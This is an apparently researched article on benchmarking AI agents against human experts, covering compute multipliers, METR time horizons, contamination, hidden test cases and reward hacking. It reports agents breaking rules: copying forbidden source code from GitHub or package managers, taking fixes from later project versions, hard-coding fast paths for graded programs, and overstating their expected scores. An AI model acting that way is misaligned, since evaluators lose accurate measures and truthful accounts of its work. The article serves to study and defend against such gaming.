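The run records suggest that beating the experts on TasteVal means finding good combinations of known methods with less compute. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results, yet its compute multiplier was 1.72. An AI model classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The human submissions had none either, and 72% of them combined published methods with little change.

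### Equal computing, unequal spending

Jaffe and Sherburn argue that their results may understate what agents can do, because the experts cost about 32 times as much. With the same budget as an expert, an agent could think for longer or make many attempts. More thinking seems to help. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. A harness that made it keep thinking between experiments improved its efficiency by another 38% for 53% more money, although that gain could be due to chance.

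The costs also raise a question about whether to compare agents and experts at equal GPU hours. At the team's price of $2.50 an hour, 40 GPU hours cost $100, about 1% of the cost of a human run. A company that wanted these eight tasks done would double the GPU budget to save a few hours of the expert's time. Holding GPU hours equal makes more sense as a model of a frontier lab, where a single experiment can be very expensive, but TasteVal's tasks are far smaller.

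### Past contestants and published solutions

A benchmark can also compare agents with results that people produced for other reasons. MLE-bench (2024) uses 75 contests from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and measures how often an agent's result is good enough for a medal against the human entrants.

Past competitions provide a much larger group of experts for comparison than any research team could hire, and many of them were trying hard to win. But researchers can't standardize the conditions afterwards. Entrants used their own hardware and worked alone or in teams for as long as the contest lasted. An agent that enters years later has newer software and may have been trained on the winning solutions. A medal is also a pass mark whose difficulty depends on who else entered.

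*ResearchGym* uses published research in a similar way. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers that had won recognition at leading AI conferences in 2025. They gave the agent each paper's data, scoring scripts and older methods for comparison, but withheld the method the paper had introduced. The agent has to invent something at least as good, and its main score is

agent's score / paper's score.

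An agent running on GPT-5 made three attempts at each of five papers. Only one of the 15 runs beat the older methods it had started with, and that run also beat the paper's result. The agent therefore surpassed published researchers on one task in five when judged by its best attempt, although it usually failed to improve on its starting point. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, but the choice between counting best or typical attempts affects any comparison in which results vary a lot from run to run.

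Dividing an agent's score by the paper's score can also give the agent a high result when it hasn't improved on older methods. If the paper scored 80 and an older method scored 76, an agent that reran the older method would get 76 / 80 = 0.95. TasteVal's performance multiplier avoids this by subtracting the weak solution's score first.

### Comparison with a professional's work

Many deliverables, such as a report or a set of drawings, have no natural score. For these, an expert can compare two versions, one by an agent and one by a professional, and choose the better one. The comparison should be blind, because people may judge work differently if they know an AI produced it.

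OpenAI's GDPval compares agents' work with professionals' work on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Industry experts wrote the tasks. The main result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which experts prefer the agent's work to the professional's. GDPval also records how long the professionals took and what their work cost.

A win rate of 50% means that graders are as likely to prefer the agent's work as the professional's, so the result depends heavily on how good the professional was and how much effort they put in. The win rate also ignores how much better or worse the agent's work is. An agent could win 60% of the comparisons by a little and lose the other 40% because of mistakes that would get an employee fired. An agent that always wins scores 100% whether its work is slightly better or far better.

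### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human experts to measure how hard tasks are, rather than to compete with agents for the best result. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the *50% time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate.

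METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It averages the times of the successful attempts, using a geometric mean. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 to near 0 as the tasks get longer. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* points out, the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. It can be written as

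P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls. When t = h, the probability is exactly one half. For the 80% horizon, (t / h)^β has to equal 1/4. With β = 1, an agent that has a 50% horizon of two hours therefore has an 80% horizon of only half an hour.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for the time an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

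### Where the time horizon stands

The main problem with the time horizon is that measuring it requires knowing how long people take on tasks at the limit of agents' abilities, and those tasks now take people days. When METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses sources such as experts' estimates.

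The results for strong models are therefore very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Analysis choices also matter more as fewer tasks in the collection remain hard for the models. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' horizons changed less. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

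On 20 November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Progress on tasks with automatic checks is still exponential, but models do worse when the work needs judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. But METR now rates models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

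The human baseline can be a standard that staff apply to their own work, without timing them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the work of the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### How far to trust the human times

The professionals METR timed were new to the projects they worked on. METR says its human times are therefore probably longer than those of someone who already knows the code, and that a two-hour task is best understood as two hours for a new hire or freelancer. So an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

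Another bias makes the human times too short. METR averages only the successful attempts, but the people who failed would presumably have needed longer. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the failures in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR tended to assign stronger people to the harder tasks, and the available data don't show whether it did.

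Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are barely more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and similarly treats the horizon as a summary of one benchmark, one that varies with the chosen human baseline and type of task.

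Jaffe and Sherburn considered using a time horizon for TasteVal but decided against it. A time horizon requires both a pass mark, which their continuous scores don't have, and human results along the whole scale. The compute multiplier requires only one human reference point per task.

### Experts who work with AI

TasteVal bars its human experts from using AI to design experiments. This separates human performance from AI performance, but it makes the baseline less like current practice, since many experts now do their research with AI. A lab choosing a model will often want to know how much more its staff can do with one model than with another.

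METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study of that question. Two METR researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. The participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 8 / 4.4, or about 1.8x. This is the same calculation as TasteVal's compute multiplier, with human hours in place of GPU hours. Because both groups had AI help, METR didn't need to find experts willing to work without it.

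## Memorised and leaked solutions

Any comparison between agents, or between an agent and a human expert, assumes that the agent works out the answer during the test. *Contamination* undermines that assumption. It is the exposure of a model to a benchmark's tasks or solutions before or during the test, and it can happen in four ways:

- *Training on the tasks.* Mined tasks come from public repositories, and AI developers train their models on code from those repositories.
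- *Training on related material.* A model that never saw the fix for a bug may still have read release notes or documentation that describe it.
- *Finding the answer online during the test.* An agent that can search the web may come across the original fix or a copy of the benchmark.
- *Finding the answer inside the environment.* The solution may be in the project's version history, in a leftover file or even in the task description.

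SWE-bench has had two leaks inside the environment. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) describes one of them, in which some models switched a project to a later version where the developers had already fixed the bug, then submitted the difference between the two versions as their own patch. SWE-bench closed this loophole in October 2025. Fewer than 1% of the solutions in the 20 most recent submissions had used it, so it probably raised those scores by less than one percentage point.

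The other leak was in the task descriptions. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches from an early agent. In about a third of those cases, the issue text contained the complete solution, usually because the person who reported the bug had also worked out how to fix it. This makes the tasks easier for every model, without giving any one model an obvious advantage.

### Exposure, recall and inflation

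People often conflate three claims about contamination: that a model has seen a task, that it can recite the solution, and that it scores higher as a result. A model can see a solution in training without retaining it. It can also recite the fix for a bug that it would have fixed anyway, in which case memorisation hasn't raised its score.

An agent can find many leaked answers without its score rising much. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, gave Google's Gemini Deep Research 100 questions from the medical exam benchmark MedQA. For 60 of them, the agent visited a web page that contained both the question and its answer. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaked answers can't have added much more than two points. Memorisation may have contributed to the 97%, because MedQA has been public for years, but this experiment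 can't show whether it did.

### Asking models to recite

The probe behind OpenAI's decision to drop SWE-bench Verified tested whether models had seen the tasks and could recall them. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 was given the task's ID, description, tests and gold patch, and it could reword its questions or write the first words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. Another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

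All three models reproduced a solution or exact details of the task text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 was given part of one sentence from a Django issue and produced the condition the developers had added to the login code. Gemini was given only a task's ID and produced details of the description and the corrected pattern for checking usernames. Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy.

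The Claude example is weaker evidence of a leaked solution than the other two. The Astropy fix is to delete the lines that Claude quoted, so Claude was reciting the old code, which any agent working on the task can read. OpenAI also published examples without saying how many tasks were affected, so the probe doesn't show how common such recall is or how much it raises scores.

Tests of recall need a comparison, because a programmer who knows Django well can often guess which file contains a bug. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models only a project's name and the text of an issue, then asked which file needed changing. The best accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified but 53% on tasks from projects outside SWE-bench. The outside tasks included 245 from popular projects such as NumPy and PyTorch, whose code the models had probably also seen in training.

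In a second test, the researchers deleted the functions that the real fix had changed and asked models to write them again without a specification. On SWE-bench, up to 35% of the five-token sequences in the models' code also appeared in the original, compared with at most 18% on other benchmarks.

Both gaps suggest that the models had memorised SWE-bench material in particular. But some of the difference could come from the projects, since a bug is easier to locate in a project with clear file names. Neither test measures score inflation, because the models didn't have to repair anything.

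### How much familiarity adds to a score

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined both recall and scores. In the recall test, people revealed each task description to a model piece by piece and checked whether its responses included details they hadn't yet shown. Every model showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. That count includes cases in which the model only named an affected file, which it might have done from general knowledge of the project. For more than 18% of the tasks, the model recalled part of the actual patch or tests, which is much harder to explain by general knowledge.

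To measure the effect on scores, the team disguised the projects. It reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, changed the order of definitions within files and rewrote the code around each bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A translation layer changed the names in the agent's commands back to the originals, so the usual tests still worked. The team also ran those tests on the reordered and rewritten code to confirm that the bug was still there and nothing else had broken.

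| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

Gemini's scores cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, which may be why they fell the most. For the three other models, renaming alone lowered scores by between 6.0 and 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0. The agents also had to search much more. On one Django task, the agent took 37 actions in the original project and 217 in the disguised one, and submitted the same patch both times.

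The disguise might simply have made the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model solved 17.27% with or without it. This suggests that the disguise doesn't add difficulty, but 17.27% is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the model lost about a quarter of its successes when the tasks were disguised. The same proportional loss here would be four or five tasks, and chance variation could mask a difference that small.

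The drop reflects more than memorised solutions. An engineer who had worked on Django for years would also slow down if somebody renamed everything in it. The 6 to 14 points are therefore better understood as the value of knowing these projects, with an unknown part of that coming from remembering particular fixes. A company that wants an agent for its private code may not need to separate remembered fixes from general familiarity, since the model won't have seen that code.

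### Why memory helps most where tests are too strict

Remembering a solution doesn't raise a model's score on a task it would have solved anyway. It helps most when the tests require a detail that is missing from the task description, because the model can't reliably infer that detail by reasoning alone.

For example, one of the 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved was a Django task whose tests need a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that such a parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" (versions of Django) and implemented it. OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes, so the model could have known about the parameter without memorising the patch.

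A simple calculation shows how this can distort a comparison. Let f be the share of tasks whose tests demand an unstated detail, k the share of those details that a model remembers, and p its success rate on the other tasks. If the model passes a flawed task only when it remembers the detail, its score is

(1 − f)p + fk.

Suppose that f, the share of flawed tasks, is 16%, close to OpenAI's minimum estimate for SWE-bench Verified, and that two models both solve 90% of the sound tasks. A model that has memorised none of the details needed to pass the flawed tasks scores about 76%, and one that has memorised half of them scores about 84%. The eight-point gap would come from memorisation but look like a difference in programming ability.

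GPT-5.2's passes on these 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. Lucky guesses, rather than memory, may explain some of them, but memory could also have helped on tasks outside this group. Repairing overly strict tests would take away much of the advantage of having seen the solutions, even if nobody could remove them from the training data.

### Answers found during the test

Web search creates a different problem, because even a model that has never seen a benchmark can find the answers. Wang and colleagues studied this on six sets of medical questions and distinguished three levels of leakage:

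1. The search results include a site that is likely to host the benchmark or its source material.
2. The agent opens a page with the text or source of the question, but not the answer.
3. The agent opens a page with both the question and the answer.

Only the third level consistently helped. On the MedMCQA benchmark, an agent called Tongyi Deep Research found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its provisional answers were right 19% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 79% of the time one turn later. The 19% figure is low partly because the researchers counted a turn with no provisional answer as wrong.

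The effect on the overall score was much smaller. Leaving out the questions with leaked answers lowers the agent's MedMCQA score from 87.3% to about 85%, calculated from the published subgroups. This comparison assumes that the remaining questions are about as hard as the ones removed.

Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflated the agent's score by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. This looks too high, because their detector found leaked answers for only three of the 149, which could add at most two points unless it missed some. The 4% probably comes from the gap between the agent's score on the whole set (24.8%) and its score on questions without even the first level of leakage (20.8%), but those questions may have been harder.

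Engineering solutions are longer than answers to exam questions, which makes copying easier to detect. *Agent2World* (2025) tests agents that write code or formal rules to simulate an environment. It compares everything the agent retrieved from the web with the reference solution and flags any shared sequence of ten tokens. This check found no copying on 50 tasks from two benchmarks. It is easy to run and repeat, but it would miss a page that explains the solution in different words or uses different variable names.

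### Keeping solutions out of training

OpenAI recommends canary strings and passwords for benchmarks published online. A *canary string* is a unique sequence of characters that designers put in their files so that AI developers can recognise the files and remove them from training data. A password prevents web crawlers from reading the files. Both help prevent accidental training on the benchmark, but a canary works only if developers filter for it, and anyone with the password can repost the contents. Neither gives much protection to mined tasks, because the original bug report and fix are still on GitHub without a password or canary.

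Another approach is to use tasks newer than the model's training data. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Live keep collecting recent issues. A model can't have memorised a fix that didn't exist when its training ended, although it may know the rest of the project well. This protection ends when developers train a new model on more recent data. The benchmark then needs new tasks, which makes it harder to compare scores over time. Chen and colleagues add that recent issues are limited in number and variety.

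Authored tasks don't depend on dates in the same way, because nobody has published the solutions. To check that none of the 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE duplicated an existing one, Vrdoljak and colleagues compared them with 499,647 records from 93 public datasets, and an AI judge reviewed the closest matches. It found no duplicates, although a minority of the tasks change the same component as a public task. The team still monitors the projects in case a maintainer publishes a similar change. But the surrounding code is public, so agents have some of the familiarity with it that Chen and colleagues tried to remove.

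A task written for a benchmark also stops being new once its designers publish it. ExpertCrowd-SWE therefore has released 24 tasks and keeps 76 private as a *held-out split*. The public tasks show outsiders what the benchmark is like, and future models shouldn't be able to train on the private ones.

A held-out split can also help detect contamination, because a model that has trained on the public tasks should do better on those than on the private ones. With only 24 public tasks, this comparison would detect only large effects. If scores vary as much from task to task as Claude Opus 5.5's do, a gap of less than about 11 points could plausibly be due to chance.

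Jaffe and Sherburn go further with TasteVal and keep all eight of its tasks private. Because no solutions are online, they can let agents use the internet during the test.

Tasks can leak even if the designers keep all of them private. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the task to the company that runs it, so the designers have to trust that company not to train on it. The 24 experts who worked on TasteVal's tasks also know what they involve.

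### Keeping solutions out of the test

Removing later commits from the version history prevents an agent from copying the fix from them. ExpertCrowd-SWE does this and puts the reference solution and the hidden grader in a directory the agent has no permission to read. These measures don't stop a model from reproducing a solution it has memorised, and they are easy to get wrong because solutions can be in many other places.

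Yang and colleagues discovered this while building ProgramBench, in which agents recreate existing programs. At first, the team compiled each program and then had an AI agent delete the source code. It often missed hidden files, caches and by-products of the compilation, which the agents under test then found. The team switched to compiling the program in one container, an isolated software environment, and copying only the finished program into a fresh one. This is safer because the designers choose what to include and don't have to think of everything that needs deleting.

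ProgramBench and ExpertCrowd-SWE both use an offline sandbox, which prevents web searches and downloads. It doesn't stop an agent from recalling memorised solutions or finding them in files already inside the environment. It also makes the work less realistic, since engineers routinely look up documentation and install software.

Cole and colleagues try to preserve some of that realism in OWE-Bench with a dated web snapshot. Agents can search and read a copy of the web from 1 October 2026, but can't download packages, code, data or models. Agents can't find solutions posted after that date, and a model tested a year later will have the same pages available. However, the snapshot may still contain useful solutions that were already online. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't control for search rankings or for what the models already know. A newer model may have read during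 training about solutions that are missing from the snapshot.

OWE-Bench can allow this much reading because its designers accept a task only if adapting public work still leaves a lot of engineering. *PhysDesignBench* gives agents even more help. In 10 of its 26 tasks, the agent receives a published paper about an optical device and has to rebuild the device in a simulator. Every final design was valid, but no combination of model and harness met the performance targets on more than three of the ten. Without the original implementation, the agents had to work out the design choices missing from the paper. For work like this, a leaked description compromises the benchmark much less than a leaked design file would.

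### Rebuilding public programs

ProgramBench is a useful test of these distinctions because the source code of every program in it is public. Its 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. The agent gets the user documentation and a compiled program that it can run but not read. It must write source code for a program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests, with a median of 770 per task, compare the new program's behaviour with the original's.

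Models have very probably trained on the source code of software as popular as SQLite. Yet none of the nine models that Yang and colleagues reported on in May 2026 passed every test on any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the tasks. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. But they show that a model can be exposed to a program's code and still be unable to reproduce the whole program.

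The models' programs also don't look like copies. Among solutions that passed at least three-quarters of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines of code, compared with 3,068 for the originals. The models typically used three files where the original developers had used 15. The models could still have remembered an algorithm or an obscure feature, which would help them but be harder to spot.

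The team tested for copying more directly by requiring each agent to use a different programming language from the original. If models were mainly reproducing memorised source code, their scores should have fallen. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models, and barely changed for the rest.

These results are hard to interpret. The Claude models may have relied on memorised solutions, or they may just have been worse in the other languages. The GPT models may have gained because the rule led them to use languages they handle better. A model could also translate memorised code into another language, so an unchanged score doesn't rule out memorisation.

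In presenting *ProgramBench Vetted*, its set of 50 similar tasks, Vetto, a company that builds such tasks, argues that exposure matters less here than people might expect. It compares the problem to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't infer "B is A". A model may know what a piece of source code does and still fail to work back from the program's behaviour to the code. The analogy fits the low scores, but it doesn't show how much a stronger model could retrieve.

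Looking up the source code during the test is a much more obvious problem. Yang and colleagues repeated the benchmark with four models that had internet access but were told not to look for the source. Nine AI judges, three from each of three model families, read the record of every run. A majority of them found that the agent had broken the rules on 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. In most of these cases, the agent had obtained the original source code, for example by copying it from GitHub or installing the program through a package manager.

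The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the first three models. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of third-party libraries that the program uses, which were already on the machine. Five judges called this cheating and four didn't. In another run, it read the project's public documentation online, which four judges called cheating and five didn't.

These rates therefore depend partly on which lookups the judges counted as forbidden. Yang and colleagues blocked the internet entirely, which is simpler than defining every forbidden kind of lookup, but it means ProgramBench can't measure how well agents use online documentation.

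### Secrecy and outside audits

Keeping a benchmark's tasks and tests private protects it from contamination, but also makes its mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Outsiders could audit SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro because the tasks and tests were public. If the designers had kept them all private, people might have continued to blame the models when the tests rejected correct patches.

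Meta's researchers released ProgramBench, so Vetto could examine its tasks and report problems such as duplicate tests and ways to exploit the grading. Vetto then built 50 replacement tasks with more checks and kept them private. Its methods may well be better, but outsiders can't examine the replacements as Vetto examined the originals.

TasteVal has the same problem. Readers have to trust Jaffe and Sherburn that the tasks are realistic, the instructions are fair and the scoring works. The unused task they published shows how the team writes instructions, but readers can't use it to find faults in the real tasks.

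Publishing a sample of tasks is a reasonable compromise, but a small sample leaves many tasks unchecked. Suppose auditors examined ExpertCrowd-SWE's 24 public tasks and found no flaws. Even if the designers had chosen those tasks at random from a much larger set, up to 12% of that set could still be flawed, at the usual 95% confidence level. The sample would be less informative if the designers had published the tasks they were most confident about.

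Designers could also give independent auditors confidential access to the private tasks and let them publish the number and kinds of flaws they find. Alternatively, designers could release private tasks when they retire them. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to replace public tasks with new ones from time to time. If they eventually published the held-out tasks and the agents' work too, outsiders could check old scores once the solutions were no longer useful for cheating.

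The right amount of secrecy depends on the task. A bug fix may be only a few lines long, and a model that has memorised those lines can get full marks, so publishing the fix can quickly make the task useless. An open-ended task with a continuous score may stay useful longer after publication, because a known solution still leaves room for improvement. Its grader is also often more complicated, which makes outside checks more valuable. OWE-Bench is open to such checks, but a future model trained on the released records of agents' runs could start with the best ideas from earlier attempts, and its higher score would partly reflect other models' work.

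## Hidden test cases and attempts to game the grader

Even an agent that has never seen a solution can get a misleading score if it can test its work on the same cases that determine its final result. Suppose an agent tries 100 versions of a program that are all equally good, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about two points. The version with the best score will score about five points higher on these cases than it would on new ones.

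The usual solution is to let the agent measure its work on one set of cases and to compute the final score on another. Machine-learning researchers similarly choose between versions of a model on a validation set and keep a test set for the end. In OWE-Bench's aircraft task, the agent gets a parts catalogue, the autopilot's code and twelve test flights, but it can't run the simulator that grades the design. The simulator then flies the aircraft in 34 hidden conditions, with different missions and winds. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks, calls this principle "public checks, hidden grading". *SWE-bench Science* (2026) also keeps private tests outside the agent's workspace and reports the public and private scores separately.

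*Frontier-Eng* doesn't make this separation, because its agents get repeated feedback from the same simulator that sets their final score. That is reasonable when the task is to solve one fixed problem. A truss in a design competition only has to carry the loads in the rules, so what matters is its weight under those loads. Using the same simulator is less suitable for a flight controller, which should also work in conditions the agent never tried. Some *Frontier-Eng* tasks average the score over several scenarios, which makes it harder to fit a solution to any one, but the agent still sees the score it is trying to raise.

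Hidden cases also have to follow from the task description. If they test something a careful engineer couldn't have expected, they have the same flaw as the SWE-bench tests that enforce unstated requirements.

### Overfitting, reward hacking and contamination

An agent *overfits* when it improves its work on the visible cases in ways that don't carry over to others, and it can do so in good faith. *Reward hacking* means obtaining a score in a way the task doesn't permit, without doing the intended work. These two failures and contamination, the subject of the previous section, distort scores differently:

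| Failure | Visible score | Hidden score | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Too high | Not inflated | Hidden cases |
| Reward hacking | Often too high | Too high if the hack reaches the grader | Isolated grading |
| Contamination | Often too high | Often too high | New or private tasks |

Overfitting and reward hacking can look similar. One OWE-Bench task is to speed up MicroPython, a small version of Python for microcontrollers. GPT-6.1 Sol built shortcuts for individual practice programs and did little to speed up the interpreter itself. Gemini 4 Argon hard-coded fast paths for particular functions in the practice material. Cole and colleagues treated Sol's work as a failure to prepare for other programs and Argon's as reward hacking.

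An agent can also get a misleading score without breaking any rule. Shao and colleagues give an example from the AutoLab benchmark, where the task was to design an efficient sorting network and the best solution was already public. The agent submitted the published design and got full marks, with no sign in the record that it had searched for a design itself.

To separate such cases, their audit method, HackDetect, establishes whether the benchmark exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it and whether that use earned credit. Where possible, it also measures the inflation:

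G = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it.

In the comparisons the team could make, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. The team audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks and reports exposures and reward hacking in 67.0% of the runs on one benchmark, Frontier Science. The method also counts the use of public answers, so this figure is not the share of agents that broke a rule.

### The deployment gap

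Cole and colleagues scored each finished piece of work on the visible cases and on the hidden cases, using the same normalised scale for both. The *deployment gap* is the visible score minus the hidden score. They could calculate it for 21 of the 26 tasks. In four of the others, the finished work is a forecast for the hidden cases, and grading the fifth on its visible cases would have cost too much.

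Across 14 models with eight attempts each, scores on the visible test cases were on average 18 points higher than on the hidden ones (95% interval 16.0 to 19.3). The three strongest models would score about 64% on these tasks if a benchmark graded them on the visible cases, compared with 48% on the hidden ones.

The models underestimated the drop. After each run, the researchers gave the model its log and asked it to forecast both scores. All 14 models overestimated their hidden scores, by 21 points on average, and predicted a gap of only 5.5 points between the two scores. Each model also gave an 80% confidence range for the hidden score, but only 55% of these ranges contained it. These forecasts came after the run, so they may differ from what the agent would have predicted when it submitted. However, the estimates that agents wrote during their runs were also too high, by 25 points.

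The size of the gap depends heavily on what the hidden cases test:

| Relation between visible and hidden cases | Tasks | Average gap | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of case | 9 | 10.6 | 0.0 (seismic simulation) | 54.3 (compressing a record of database changes) |
| Visible cases come with their answers | 4 | 20.9 | 10.3 (rebuilding parts from 3D scans) | 34.9 (arranging functions in a program) |
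| Hidden cases differ by design | 8 | 23.8 | −2.6 (quantum-chemistry code) | 69.9 (filling gaps in satellite images) |

Two software tasks, the database task and MicroPython, account for most of the gap in the first row. The gap on the other seven averages about two points. Software can work on every example and then fail completely on an unfamiliar input. About one software attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

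In the last row, two tasks test whether a model works on machines or regions that are missing from the agent's data. Their gaps are 67 and 70 points, compared with an average of 9 for the other six tasks. Some loss is unavoidable in such tasks, so overfitting doesn't account for all of it. But the agents expected gaps of only 15 to 18 points, even though they knew the conditions would change.

A gap can also arise because the hidden cases are harder. Cole and colleagues checked this on the concrete-building task by grading the best-known designs on both sets. The agents' gap was 10.7 points larger than the gap for those designs, which suggests the agents had fitted their methods to the visible buildings. About half of this excess was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. The raw gap on that task averages only 3 points across all 14 models, so a small gap doesn't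 rule out overfitting either.

### How visible cases change the ranking

Most models would keep roughly the same rank if OWE-Bench scored them on the visible test cases instead of the hidden ones, since the two rankings have a correlation of 0.96. The exception is Gemini 4 Argon, which would rise from eighth place to fifth. Its visible score is 35 points higher than its hidden score, compared with a gap of 10 to 22 points for the other models.

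Much of that rise comes from tasks in which agents write programs to reconstruct machine parts. In two of these tasks, Argon ranks first on the visible parts but seventh and eighth on the hidden ones. In one attempt, it rebuilt two example parts perfectly, then scored 0.14 and 0.00 on hidden parts of the same kinds. Without the reconstruction tasks, Argon would move up only one place, but its gap would still be the largest.

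Cole and colleagues suggest that training which rewards a model for passing visible tests might cause this behaviour, but they haven't tested that explanation.

### Why more checking didn't help

The agents already checked their work a great deal. In half of the runs, they mentioned that the solution might fail on other cases, but the forecasts for those runs were just as overconfident.

To see whether further checks would help, the researchers gave 192 finished solutions from two tasks another hour of work. They told some agents only to improve the solution, and told others to also compare every change with the existing version and keep the original unless a change proved better. Agents told to compare resubmitted the original in 18% of runs, compared with 3% for the others, but their hidden scores were no better (a difference of −0.1 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 1.7). In 80 of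 the 92 runs that made a solution worse, the visible score had stayed level or risen.

The self-checks in Sol's part-reconstruction programs did improve the work, but they improved its apparent quality more. When the team disabled them, hidden scores fell by 26 points and visible scores fell by 47.

The likely problem is that agents mostly tested cases like the ones they already had. In the database task, Claude Opus 5.5 tested only patterns that its rules already handled. In a task on detecting machine faults, Sol tuned its method on a simulator it had written, which was much easier than the real machines. An agent might do better if it deliberately looked for unfamiliar inputs, but the experiment with the extra hour didn't specifically test that.

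### What visible scores are still good for

A visible score can be far too high and still help an agent choose between solutions. Cole and colleagues compared three ways of choosing one of a model's eight attempts at a task:

| Choice | Average hidden score |
|---|---|
| A random attempt | 25.8 |
| The attempt with the best visible score | 32.2 |
| The attempt with the best hidden score | 38.0 |

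An agent can't make the third choice because it never sees the hidden scores, but that choice shows the largest possible gain. Choosing by visible score achieves (32.2 − 25.8) / (38.0 − 25.8), or about 52%, of that gain.

The third choice also benefits from luck on the particular hidden cases, as in the example with 100 versions. On 16 new buildings, the solutions with the best visible scores did slightly better than those with the best original hidden scores. The 52% is therefore probably an underestimate.

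Visible scores are less useful for choosing between solutions when the gap between visible and hidden scores is large. Choosing by visible score recovered 71% of the possible gain in physical engineering and machine learning but only 34% in software. On the machine-fault task, every solution got a perfect visible score, so the score couldn't distinguish between them.

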